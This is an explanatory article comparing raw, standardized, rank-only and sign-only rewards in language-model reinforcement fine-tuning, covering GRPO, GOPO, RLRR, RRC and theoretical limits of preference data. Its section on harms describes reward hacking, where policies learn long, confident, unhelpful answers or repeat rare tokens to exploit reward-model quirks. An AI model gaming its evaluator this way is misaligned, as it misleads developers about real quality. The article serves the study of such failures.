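# Rank-only and sign-only rewards in language model fine-tuning

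## How a reward score becomes a model update

Reinforcement learning is a standard method for fine-tuning a large language model after it has learned to predict text. The model writes responses to a prompt, an evaluator scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The evaluator can be a person, a second language model, or a reward model, which is a network trained, usually on human comparisons, to give a response a number. In mathematics and programming, the evaluator is often a program that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

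Ordinarily, the scores determine whether an update makes a response more or less likely, and by how much. A response that scores far above the others gets a larger increase in probability than one that scores just above them. Rank-only rewards replace the scores with their order, so the gaps between scores no longer affect the update. Sign-only rewards keep only whether to make each response more or less likely. Some researchers favour keeping only the order because they distrust the sizes of the scores. Others want the sizes because order doesn't show whether the best response scored slightly or far above the rest, and a third group would keep the sizes but bound them. The most widely used algorithm already discards much of the information in the scores, so it is easy to misjudge what each proposal discards.

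### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual pipeline. Developers first train the model to imitate answers that people wrote. They then ask people to compare the model's responses, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer, and fit a reward model to the comparisons. Finally, they use the reward model's scores to train the language model, which at this stage is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses given a prompt. They measure how far the policy has moved by comparing it with the reference policy, a frozen copy from before this stage.

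The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means that people choose A 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 4 means 98%. To fit the reward model, developers run it on both responses in each comparison and adjust it to lower the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). That loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 0.007 when it leads by 5. Pairs that the reward model has in the wrong order or nearly tied therefore affect training most, while pairs that it already separates widely in the right order have almost no effect.

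The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change any predicted preference (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and developers have to pick one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, shifted the scores so that human-written answers averaged 0 before reinforcement learning began. The earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) also set the scale, normalizing the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

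The gap between two reward scores is the predicted log odds that people prefer the higher-scored response, so a gap of 4 means twice the log odds of a gap of 2. The reward model thus produces a cardinal signal, in which the size of a difference has meaning, although it learned from an ordinal signal, which shows only which response is better. It learns the sizes from disagreement among labelers. If people choose response A over response B three times in four, the best-fitting gap is log 3, about 1.1. If they choose A every time, no finite gap is best, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Disagreement is common in practice, and the labelers for InstructGPT agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. A gap therefore measures how consistently people prefer A, not how much better they think it is. A response with one fewer typo might win nearly every comparison and get a large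 gap.

### From a score to a gradient

In the last stage the aim is to raise J, the average reward of the responses that the policy π produces. Policy-gradient methods do this by sampling. They rest on the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, which turns the gradient of an average into another average, one that an algorithm can estimate from samples:

∇J = average, over responses y that the policy samples, of r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)

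Here x is the prompt, and ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely. The reward multiplies that direction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calls this multiplier the "gradient coefficient" and compares training methods by it. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for every example.

Raw rewards work poorly as multipliers for the gradient. If every reward is positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled response, even the worst, and the differences between responses show only after many samples. Subtracting a well-chosen baseline b, a number that does not depend on the response, reduces this noise. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives a short proof that the subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all possible responses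 sum to 1, so the average of b · ∇log π equals b times the gradient of 1, which is 0. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and its sign and size set the direction and size of the response's update.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* did away with that network. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and gives response i the advantage

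Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

In the basic version of GRPO, with one score per response, every token in a response gets the same advantage. The DeepSeek researchers used groups of 64 responses and argued that group-relative scoring suits reward models because these learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes GRPO as the workhorse of reinforcement learning for reasoning.

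A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, also restrains the update. Training then maximizes average reward minus β times the divergence. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts far from where it started may exploit the flaws instead of improving. InstructGPT's trainers subtracted the penalty from the reward. GRPO keeps it as a separate term, with β = 0.04 in DeepSeek's run, so a developer can change how advantages are computed without changing the penalty. With raw or centred rewards, the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. Standardizing the rewards removes that dependence. Many reasoning recipes now set β to 0. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* justifies this by arguing that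 a rule-based checker, unlike a reward model, does not become less accurate as the responses change.

The other device, clipping, stops PPO and GRPO from pushing a token further in the favoured direction once its probability has moved a set fraction away from its value at sampling. On the first gradient step after sampling, no probability has moved yet, so clipping does nothing. The DeepSeek run took only one step per batch, so the reward affected the update only through the advantage.

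### Five levels of signal

A reward can take several forms between the evaluator's raw score and a plus or minus sign. For each form, the table gives the multiplier and the changes to a prompt's rewards that leave the multipliers unchanged.

| Signal | Multiplier for response i | Changes that make no difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw reward | rᵢ | None |
| Centred reward | rᵢ − group mean | Adding one constant to all the rewards |
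| Standardized reward (GRPO) | (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation | Adding a constant, or multiplying all the rewards by one positive number |
| Rank | A fixed value for each place in the order | Any change that keeps the order |
| Sign | +1 or −1 | Any change that keeps each reward on its side of the threshold |

Subtracting the group's mean reward from each score loses no useful information, because Bradley–Terry scores have no meaningful zero. It also preserves the aim of raising average reward. In a group of G responses, the mean includes the response's own score, which makes each advantage (G − 1)/G times what it would be with a baseline from the other responses alone. This factor is the same for every response, so adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it.

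Dividing by the standard deviation makes the mean squared advantage in a group exactly 1, whatever the spread of the scores. A prompt whose responses differ widely in score therefore gets an update of the same overall strength as one whose responses barely differ. This means GRPO already discards each prompt's scale. A rank transform replaces the rewards in a group with fixed values that depend only on their order, so the only further information it removes is the spacing within the group. Comparing GRPO with a rank rule tests whether that spacing is useful, but not whether scale is useful, because neither method keeps it. Testing scale requires comparing GRPO with plain centring.

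*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes such a variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), which does not divide by the standard deviation and so returns to the second row of the table. The paper argues that GRPO's division favours questions whose rewards have a small spread. With rewards of 0 and 1, those are the questions that the policy nearly always or hardly ever gets right. Suppose two prompts have eight responses each, with one correct response for the first prompt and four for the second. With centring alone, the absolute advantages for the first prompt add up to 44% of the total for the second, and GRPO raises that to 66%. Lambert is less sure that this is a defect, since a hard question that one sample in eight got right may be just the one to learn from. The paper's experiment, which trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, does not settle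 the question. Dr. GRPO held accuracy while making wrong answers much shorter, but it also drops GRPO's division by response length, and that change would be expected to shorten them.

The sign in the last row depends on a threshold, and the choice of threshold determines what information the sign keeps. If the threshold is the group median, the sign is a coarser version of the rank. If it is the group mean, the sign still depends on the magnitudes of the scores even though it doesn't show them, because one very large score can raise the mean enough to flip the sign of another response whose rank has not changed.

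### Two groups of five responses

Suppose a reward model gives five responses to one prompt the scores 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 6.0. The mean is 2.12 and the standard deviation is 1.94. The table's rank column uses the equally spaced values from −2 to 2 that *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) proposes.

| Reward | Centred | Standardized | Rank | Sign (about the mean) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
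| 1.0 | −1.12 | −0.58 | −2 | −1 |
| 1.1 | −1.02 | −0.53 | −1 | −1 |
| 1.2 | −0.92 | −0.47 | 0 | −1 |
| 1.3 | −0.82 | −0.42 | 1 | −1 |
| 6.0 | 3.88 | 2.00 | 2 | +1 |

GRPO pushes the fourth response down because it scores below the group's average, and making it more likely at the expense of a typical draw would lower the average reward. The rank rule pushes it up because it beats three of the other four. The equally spaced rank value is 4 times the share of rivals that a response beats, minus 2, so the rule in effect rewards the policy for beating its own other attempts, however small the margin. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer the fourth response to the first 57% of the time and the fifth to the fourth 99% of the time, but the rank rule places the fourth 3 above the first and the fifth only 1 above the fourth.

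The top response, by contrast, gets almost the same push from both. A standardized advantage in a group of G responses cannot exceed the square root of G − 1, which is 2 for five responses. If the reward model had given the best response 60 instead of 6, its advantage would still round to 2.00. The other four advantages would all fall between −0.51 and −0.49, so the update would hardly distinguish those responses. The limit is higher for larger groups, about 7.9 for DeepSeek's groups of 64, so a single outlier can have a much larger advantage there than under a rank rule that stops at 2.

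Now suppose the five scores are 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.04. The centred rewards run from −0.02 to 0.02, so this prompt has almost no influence on the policy. GRPO rescales the same scores to −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41, and the rank rule gives −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, as before. Because the scores are evenly spaced, the two rules agree up to a constant factor. Both give this prompt as much influence as one with widely spaced scores, even though the reward model predicts that people would choose the best response over the worst only 51% of the time. This is useful if the reward model orders near-ties correctly, because the policy learns from differences that centring would almost ignore. If the reward model orders them nearly at random, both rules amplify noise, and switching from GRPO to ranks doesn't help.

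When a checker gives only 0 or 1, ranking the scores removes no information about the spacing between them, so most of the dispute over ranks concerns graded scores from reward models and from language models used as judges.

### Where magnitude drops out

A pipeline can lose information about magnitude in three places, the first being the question people answer and the last being the policy update. In the 2019 project, people picked the best of four responses. For InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine, which yields up to 36 comparisons per prompt but doesn't show how much better one response is than another. InstructGPT's labelers also rated overall quality from 1 to 7, but those ratings were metadata and weren't used in the reward model's loss. Other projects ask how strongly people prefer one response. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic that used an eight-point scale, running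 from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other.

Even when people record how strongly they prefer a response, that information can be lost when the reward model is trained. Anthropic's researchers reduced the eight-point preference scale to a binary label before fitting the reward model, which Lambert reports is the most common practice. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception because its loss subtracted a margin from the gap between the two responses' scores. For example, if people had rated two responses 5 and 2, the margin could be 3, and the reward model had to score them 3 points further apart to reach the same loss. Meta removed the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it at larger scale.

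The policy update still receives magnitudes if they are lost at either of these places. As described above, the Bradley–Terry fit produces new magnitudes from the pattern of binary choices, which GRPO standardizes and a rank rule discards. Showing that people's stated preference strengths are worth collecting therefore does not by itself justify keeping the reward model's gaps, and people may be able to judge strength even if those gaps are unreliable. Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons, so for them the second and third places are the same.

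### The harms at issue

Instability is the most immediate harm that critics attribute to reward magnitudes. Updates become so large or erratic that the policy changes abruptly or collapses instead of improving. A raw score of 6.0 scales a response's gradient six times as much as a score of 1.0, so if the 6.0 is a fluke, most of the resulting step is also due to chance.

Reward hacking occurs when the evaluator's score rises but the quality it was meant to measure stays flat or falls. Lambert discusses it as over-optimization and describes a typical course in which the reward keeps rising through training while real quality peaks and then declines. Policies learn to write long, confident, unhelpful answers, or to repeat rare tokens that score well because of a quirk in the reward model. Such a run can look stable. The 6.0 in the example might reflect an excellent answer or a quirk of this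 kind, and we can't tell which from the five numbers.

Forgetting is when a model loses abilities during fine-tuning that it had before. Reinforcement learning worsened InstructGPT's results on public language benchmarks, and its trainers countered this by mixing gradients from the original text-prediction task into the updates. A model can forget even when the reward is accurate, if the updates that raise the reward also overwrite abilities the reward does not cover.

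## The case for keeping only the order

Reward models learn from comparisons. From this, Choi and colleagues, whose rank rule appears in the tables above, infer that a reward model's ordering of responses is more reliable than the gaps between its scores. They want the policy update to use only the order, which the reward model learned directly, because they regard the gaps as noisy and poorly calibrated.

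Niu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Absolute to Relative* that reward models sometimes give extreme scores because a wider gap between scores always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss on a comparison. An extreme score shifts the group mean towards it and distorts the advantages of ordinary responses, as the 6.0 did to the fourth response in the earlier example. With ranks, a response can be only one place above the next one down, however extreme its score.

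The gaps are more informative than either argument implies, and disagreement among labelers keeps them finite. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) proves that a network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss approximates the true gaps as well as the order, given enough comparisons and a smooth enough reward function. The bound on the error in a gap has p(1 − p) in the denominator, where p is the probability that people prefer the first response. That term is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0099 for a 99% preference, so the bound is at least 25 times looser for the lopsided pair. There is therefore much more reason to distrust large gaps than to discard small ones.

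### Where order is enough

Sun and colleagues nonetheless make the most careful argument for order. They ask what a reward model has to get right to be useful, and their answer is a condition they call order consistency. If r is the true reward and r̂ the learned one, then for any two responses a and b with different true rewards,

(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) · (r(a) − r(b)) > 0

For any two responses, the difference in learned reward has the same sign as the difference in true reward, so the learned reward is a strictly increasing function of the true one. It can widen some gaps between responses and narrow others, but it cannot change their order.

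They claim this is enough for optimization by sampling and for contextual bandits, which are problems where a learner sees a situation, picks one action and gets a reward for it. The first case is easy to check with best-of-N sampling, where the model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Any increasing function of the true reward picks the same response.

Sun and colleagues tested the scores only for choosing among responses. As an alternative to Bradley–Terry, they trained a classifier to predict whether a response had won its comparison, without showing it the competing response, and used the classifier's output as the score. Across more than 12,000 runs, with a stronger reward model in place of human labelers, choosing the best of 500 responses generally gave better results with the classifier's scores than with Bradley–Terry scores. Bradley–Terry did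 better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Sun and colleagues note that training a policy with PPO for each run would have taken too much computation, so the experiments don't show what happens when the scores are used to update a policy.

Order consistency does not guarantee that imperfect policies keep their ranking. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 10. A policy that always gives the middle response averages 1, and a policy that gives the best response a fifth of the time and the worst one otherwise averages 2. Reducing the 10 to 2 keeps the order of the responses but changes the averages to 1 and 0.4, so the first policy now scores higher. The ideal policy always gives the best response under either reward, but training passes through imperfect policies on the way. With a KL penalty, the size of each gain in reward matters even at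 the optimum, because the penalty weighs that gain against the drift needed to get it.

A rank transform removes this dependence on scale. Every order-consistent reward model ranks a group's responses as the true reward would, so it produces exactly the same update. The drawback is that the transform changes the goal, as described earlier, and the policy learns to produce responses that rank above its other attempts.

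### Ranking a reward model's scores

GOPO, the method that Choi and colleagues propose, is GRPO with a different advantage. The best of G responses has rank 1 and the worst has rank G, and each response gets

A = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4/(G − 1)

With eight responses, the advantages are 2, 1.43, 0.86, 0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2. The limits of ±2 match two standard deviations of a standardized reward.

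The rule helps only to the extent that the order is right. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, warns that GRPO misleads the policy whenever the reward model ranks a worse candidate above a better one. Ranking the scores does not correct such an error and can enlarge it. If the reward model swaps two neighbours in a group of eight, GOPO shifts each one's advantage by 0.57, however close their scores. GRPO hardly changes either advantage when the scores are nearly equal. Sun and colleagues assume that labelers err most often on close pairs, where ranking enlarges the error most.

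Choi and colleagues tested GOPO on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, sampling eight responses to each of 128 prompts at every step. The tasks were TL;DR, which asks for short summaries of online posts, and UltraChat, a set of open-ended conversations. GPT-5 compared responses from the GOPO and GRPO policies at the same point in training. It picked a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the majority determined the overall winner. The table shows GOPO's win rates, averaged over eight or ten checkpoints and three sampling temperatures.

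| Policy | TL;DR: average (range) | TL;DR: results below 0.5 | UltraChat: average (range) | UltraChat: results below 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0 of 30 | 0.51 (0.47–0.57) | 8 of 30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.53 (0.46–0.60) | 5 of 30 | 0.53 (0.47–0.60) | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 (0.52–0.61) | 0 of 24 | 0.53 (0.46–0.59) | 5 of 24 |

GOPO usually wins, but by a small margin. On UltraChat, the result for the smallest model is close to a tie. For the 4-billion-parameter model on TL;DR, all five of GOPO's losses come in the last three checkpoints, so its early lead had disappeared by the end of training.

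The more striking claim is that GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps, for example at step 100 of 200 for the largest model on TL;DR. Validation reward is the average score that the training reward model gives to responses to new prompts. A rise shows that what the policy learned carries over to those prompts, but the reward would rise just as well if the policy had learned to exploit the reward model. GPT-5 judged GOPO's earlier checkpoints level with or slightly ahead of GRPO's final policy, at 0.50 to 0.53, which partly addresses this concern. GOPO's updates are also larger at the same learning rate, which may account for part of the speed.

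A third task, IFEval, uses neither the reward model nor the judge, because a program can check whether a response follows its instructions, such as a ban on commas. Choi and colleagues report that the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached higher scores with GOPO and reached them at earlier checkpoints.

Niu and colleagues ran a similar swap on writing tasks. Their pure relative reward is

reward = (lowest rank − rank) / (lowest rank − 1)

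which gives 1 to the best response and 0 to the worst, with equal steps between. Without ties, the resulting advantages differ from GOPO's only by a constant factor. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with two existing reward models, once on the raw scores and once on the ranks of those scores, and graded the results on WritingBench, a writing benchmark scored out of 100. Ranking raised the result from 72.88 to 73.64 with one reward model and from 73.12 to 74.71 with the other. These are again small gains in GOPO's direction.

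The same swap had the opposite effect on image generation. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) presents LAIR, a method for training diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. Replacing the rewards with equally spaced ranks, with the rest of the training setup unchanged, made the results worse. LAIR fits the model to reward-based targets and doesn't use GRPO, so the result may not carry over to language models, but it counts against any general claim that reward gaps are mostly noise.

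*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reasonably recommends GRPO where a program can check the answer and GOPO where a reward model judges it. It also states that GOPO's advantage grows as the reward model gets noisier, but Choi and colleagues did not test this.

### Adding ranks to a checker's verdict

When a checker gives only 0 or 1, ranks address a lack of signal. If all the responses to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is 0. Niu and colleagues call a prompt effective if its group contains both right and wrong answers. Under GRPO, the share of effective prompts fell below 40% late in training, so most of the sampled text provided no training signal.

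Their framework, RLRR, ranks the responses so that tied groups still produce an update. The order comes from a Ranking Reward Model, a language model that reads four responses together and predicts their order. To train it, Niu and colleagues placed correct responses above incorrect ones and otherwise ordered them mostly by a conventional reward model's scores. When those scores contradicted the checker, a stronger language model supplied the order instead. During policy training, RLRR re-sorts the predicted order to put correct answers first, with shorter correct answers ahead of longer ones.

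RLRR can use the pure reward here, or a hybrid that adds a small bonus to the checker's verdict:

reward = checker's 0 or 1 + 0.1 × tanh(lowest rank / rank − 1)

The bonus runs from 0 for the last response to almost 0.1 for the first, so a wrong answer cannot outscore a right one. When all the responses in a group get the same verdict, only the bonus varies, and standardizing the rewards magnifies these small differences enough to produce a full-sized update.

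The hybrid reward keeps right and wrong answers clearly separated. In a group with six right answers and two wrong ones, standardized hybrid rewards give the right answers advantages between 0.48 and 0.63, and the wrong ones about −1.7. Under the pure reward, the right answers range from 1.53 down to −0.65, and the better wrong answer gets −1.09. The step from the worst right answer to the best wrong one is then no larger than the step between two adjacent right answers, and two right answers get negative advantages. RLRR reduces this problem by clipping advantages so that a correct response cannot get less than −0.001 and an incorrect one cannot get more than 0.001. The pure reward still treats the difference between right and wrong as one of seven steps in rank, although it is the only difference in the group that the checker has measured reliably. Niu and colleagues likewise attribute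 the pure reward's lower scores to the lack of direct supervision from the checker.

The table gives their average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks and two sets of logic puzzles, for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. DAPO is a GRPO variant that filters out prompts whose responses all got the same reward.

| Model and task | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | RLRR, hybrid | RLRR, pure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
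| 1.5B, mathematics | 52.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| 1.5B, logic | 7.4 | 12.5 | 17.6 | 24.8 | 18.8 |
| 8B, mathematics | 61.6 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 65.9 | 64.1 |
| 8B, logic | 32.4 | 54.3 | 63.3 | 64.8 | 61.9 |

The hybrid outperforms the pure form everywhere except in mathematics on the small model, where they tie. On the larger model, the pure form does no better than DAPO.

Two further experiments suggest that the gain comes mainly from having some signal in tied groups. In one, Niu and colleagues ranked right answers above wrong ones but ordered the answers within each class at random. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 36.3 with GRPO, 37.5 with the random order and 38.0 with the Ranking Reward Model, so about 70% of the improvement came without any information about quality within each class. This is probably because of the clipping. In an all-correct group, a random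 order makes about half of the responses more likely and leaves the others almost unchanged, which reinforces right answers that get no signal under GRPO. In the other experiment, RLRR led GRPO by a point with eight responses per prompt, but both scored 55.4 with sixteen, because larger groups are less often tied. These results support adding ranks to a verdict, which is different from removing magnitudes.

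### Asking for comparisons instead of scores

Some evaluators never produce a meaningful number. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses, reasons about them in writing and names the better one. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one on the same preferences as a conventional reward model. The generative model was much better at picking the preferred response, but using it as the evaluator in reinforcement learning improved the policy very little.

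They blame the usual way of converting a verdict to a score, which takes the probability of the word that names the winner. Once the model has written out its reasoning, the verdict is settled and this probability is near 0 or 1. In a related model that graded responses one at a time, only 11.7% of the probabilities fell between 0.1 and 0.9. Two responses of quite different quality can therefore get almost the same score.

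RRC (Ranking-based Reward Construction) keeps only the verdicts. In its self-competitive version, the evaluator compares every pair of responses in the group, which takes 28 comparisons for eight responses, and each response gets 0.1 for every other response it beats. To reduce chance errors, the evaluator can judge each pair eight times and take the majority verdict.

The verdicts can still form a cycle. Suppose A beats B by 8 votes to 0, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. No ranking agrees with all three. RRC approximates the ranking that overrules the fewest votes, known as the Kemeny ranking, by accepting the most lopsided verdicts first. It accepts A over B and then B over C, which together imply A over C, so it discards the 5–3 verdict for C over A. Skipping this step lowered scores on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of open-ended chat, by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter evaluator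 and by 1.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

The second version compares each response with a fixed set of anchors, responses the reference policy generated in advance for the same prompt. A response earns 0.1 for each anchor it beats. Wang and colleagues present this as the option that takes less compute, though with eight anchors it needs fewer comparisons only when a group has more than 17 responses. A fixed set also gives the policy a stable standard, whereas its own samples get harder to beat as it improves.

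For a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters, RRC with anchors and eight votes per comparison reached a win rate of 41.3% on AlpacaEval2 and 11.2% on ArenaHardV2, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The probability method, used as the baseline, reached at best 35.8% on AlpacaEval2, with written reasoning, and 8.0% on ArenaHardV2, without it. Without the extra votes, RRC reached 39.4% and 11.0% with anchors, and 38.7% and 9.0% with self-competition.

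RRC queries the evaluator more often than the baselines do, so Wang and colleagues also gave the probability method the same number of queries, using the smaller evaluator. The probability method reached at most 32.8% on AlpacaEval2, compared with 36.4% for self-competition and 35.8% for anchors, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in training models to write long research reports. The experiments held the judge, the data and the number of training steps fixed and varied only how the judge's verdicts became rewards. After one pass through the data, a policy rewarded by its share of pairwise wins scored 46.25. GRPO scored 38.60 with a single overall grade per report and 42.79 with a grade for each rubric item. After a second pass, the pairwise policy scored 50.57, but GDPO, which uses absolute rubric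 grades and standardizes each one separately, scored 50.71. Poor handling of the grades may therefore explain much of the gap. The judge used in training also graded the final reports.

Their own method replaces the full set of pairs with repeated knockout tournaments and reached 55.09. But after the first pass, tournaments in groups of four scored from 41.17 to 49.99 depending on the number of repeats, with no clear trend, so differences of a few points between methods may mean little. *ArenaRL* (2026) also replaces individual scores with tournaments, for agents that do open-ended tasks such as travel planning, and reports substantial gains over standard methods.

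Yang and colleagues point out that a purely relative reward cannot be used to tell whether the policy is improving. In RRC's self-competitive version, the average reward for eight responses is always 0.35, whether they are all excellent or all poor.

These experiments change both what the evaluator is asked to do and the form of the reward. They are good evidence that language models compare responses better than they grade them, but weaker evidence that an update should ignore the gaps between scores when it has them. The largest gain that Niu and colleagues report has the same limitation. Their Ranking Reward Model brought the policy to 81.33 on WritingBench, more than six points above anything they achieved by ranking existing scores, but it was a newly trained evaluator with its own training data.

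### Whether win counts reflect quality gaps

Wang and colleagues require a reward to preserve the order of responses and also to be "margin aware", meaning that differences in reward should be proportional to differences in quality. Their proof assumes that the reward is the true quality multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so GRPO's advantages are the same as if it had used the true quality. This is an argument for cardinal rewards, not for order alone. They argue that win counts are margin aware because a much better response beats more rivals.

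This is mostly wrong for self-competition. If the evaluator's verdicts are consistent, the win counts in a group of five are always 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The earlier group with scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 6.0 gets those counts, and so does the group whose scores run from 1.00 to 1.04. Cycles could produce other counts, but the repair step restores a strict order. The rewards are then equally spaced, as in GOPO, and the gap between two responses depends only on how many of the policy's other sampled responses rank between them. Majority voting removes more information about magnitude, because an 8–0 verdict and a 5–3 verdict both count as one win.

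Anchors can do better, depending on where they fall. Suppose that two of eight anchors are worse than all five responses in the first group, five fall between the responses scoring 1.3 and 6.0, and one is better than every response. The first four responses each beat two anchors, and the last beats seven. After standardization their advantages are −0.5 and 2, close to what GRPO computes from the raw scores, so the verdicts alone recover the large gap. But if all eight anchors are worse than all five responses, every response gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the group. This becomes more likely as the policy improves relative to the reference policy that generated the anchors.

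If recovered gaps help, anchors should score higher than self-competition. On ArenaHardV2, without extra votes, anchors score 9.8% and self-competition 8.8% with the 3-billion-parameter evaluator, and 11.0% and 9.0% with the larger one. On AlpacaEval2 the two score nearly the same, and self-competition is slightly ahead with the smaller evaluator. But anchors used 64 comparisons per prompt and self-competition used 28, so the extra comparisons could explain their lead on ArenaHardV2.

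## The case for keeping the magnitude

Fine-tuning rarely improves every answer at once, because a model has limited capacity and an update that improves its answer to one prompt can worsen its answer to another. Whether such an update is worthwhile depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss, which rankings don't record. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, an improvement worth 100. Model B leaves the error in place and gives slightly better answers to the other two prompts, each improvement worth 0.2. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is far better overall.

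### Why order cannot settle trade-offs

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that learns only which response is better for each prompt can always pick the best available model. Their proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with model 1 better on prompt 1 and model 2 better on prompt 2. Two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, but one cares more about prompt 1 and prefers model 1, while the other cares more about prompt 2 and prefers model 2. They would label every comparison the same way and so produce identical datasets, however large. The algorithm would then return the same model to both developers, and it would be the wrong model for one of them.

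Under standard axioms of choice theory, a developer ranks models by their average reward over prompts and responses. Adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change that ranking, but multiplying them by a different factor for each prompt can. Subtracting the group mean is therefore harmless here, but GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation isn't. Like a rank rule, that division discards how large the reward differences on one prompt are relative to those on another.

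Such trade-offs do seem to occur. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons while training a model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but 27 comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of those increases may be ordinary training noise.

The proof assumes that a comparison reveals only the winner. The gaps that a Bradley–Terry fit infers from disagreement don't supply the missing weights, because they measure agreement and not importance. Whitfill and Slocum make the same objection and add that datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so there is no frequency from which to estimate a gap. A reward model can partly get around that by pooling similar pairs, but the resulting gaps still measure agreement.

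### An election among strategies

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, work out how large the loss can get. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies for answering, such as replying directly or checking each step, and post-training as learning which strategy to use for which query. A model can't tell all queries apart, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them. Choosing that strategy resembles an election, with the queries as voters and the strategies as candidates.

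The example has three strategies and three queries that the model can't distinguish. The table uses numbers that meet the example's conditions. The Borda score comes from an old voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival it beats on each ballot.

| Strategy | Quality on query 1 | Quality on query 2 | Quality on query 3 | Total quality | Borda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
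| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Strategy C is the best choice because it does well on everything, but it never comes first, and A wins the Borda count. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard training on human comparisons amounts to a Borda count. GOPO's equally spaced rank values are also Borda scores, on a different scale. If each query's group contains one response from each strategy, GOPO's advantages add up across queries to 2 for A, −2 for B and 0 for C, so it favours A. GRPO's add up to 0.22, −2.00 and 1.78, so it favours C. A rank transform removes only the spacing of rewards within a group from GRPO, and here that changes which strategy is favoured.

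Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model, and any algorithm that learns from order alone, there is some set of true qualities for which the trained model falls far short of the best one available. The ratio of the best model's quality to the trained model's grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

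To see where the square root comes from, suppose there are 100 strategies and ten equal groups of queries that the model can't tell apart, each group with a different best strategy. However the trained model mixes its strategies, it uses at least one of these ten no more than 10% of the time. Suppose this strategy is worth almost 1 on its own group's queries, and every strategy is worth about 0.01 on all the other queries. These values are consistent with the comparisons, so the algorithm could not detect them. The trained model averages about 0.02 at most, but a model that always used this strategy would average about 0.11.

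The proof assumes that there are far more queries than strategies or internal representations, so the model can't treat each query separately, and that post-training adds no new strategies. Even if both assumptions hold, I would read a worst case like this cautiously, because the proof sets the true qualities after the algorithm's choices are fixed, and in the version above nine queries in ten hardly matter.

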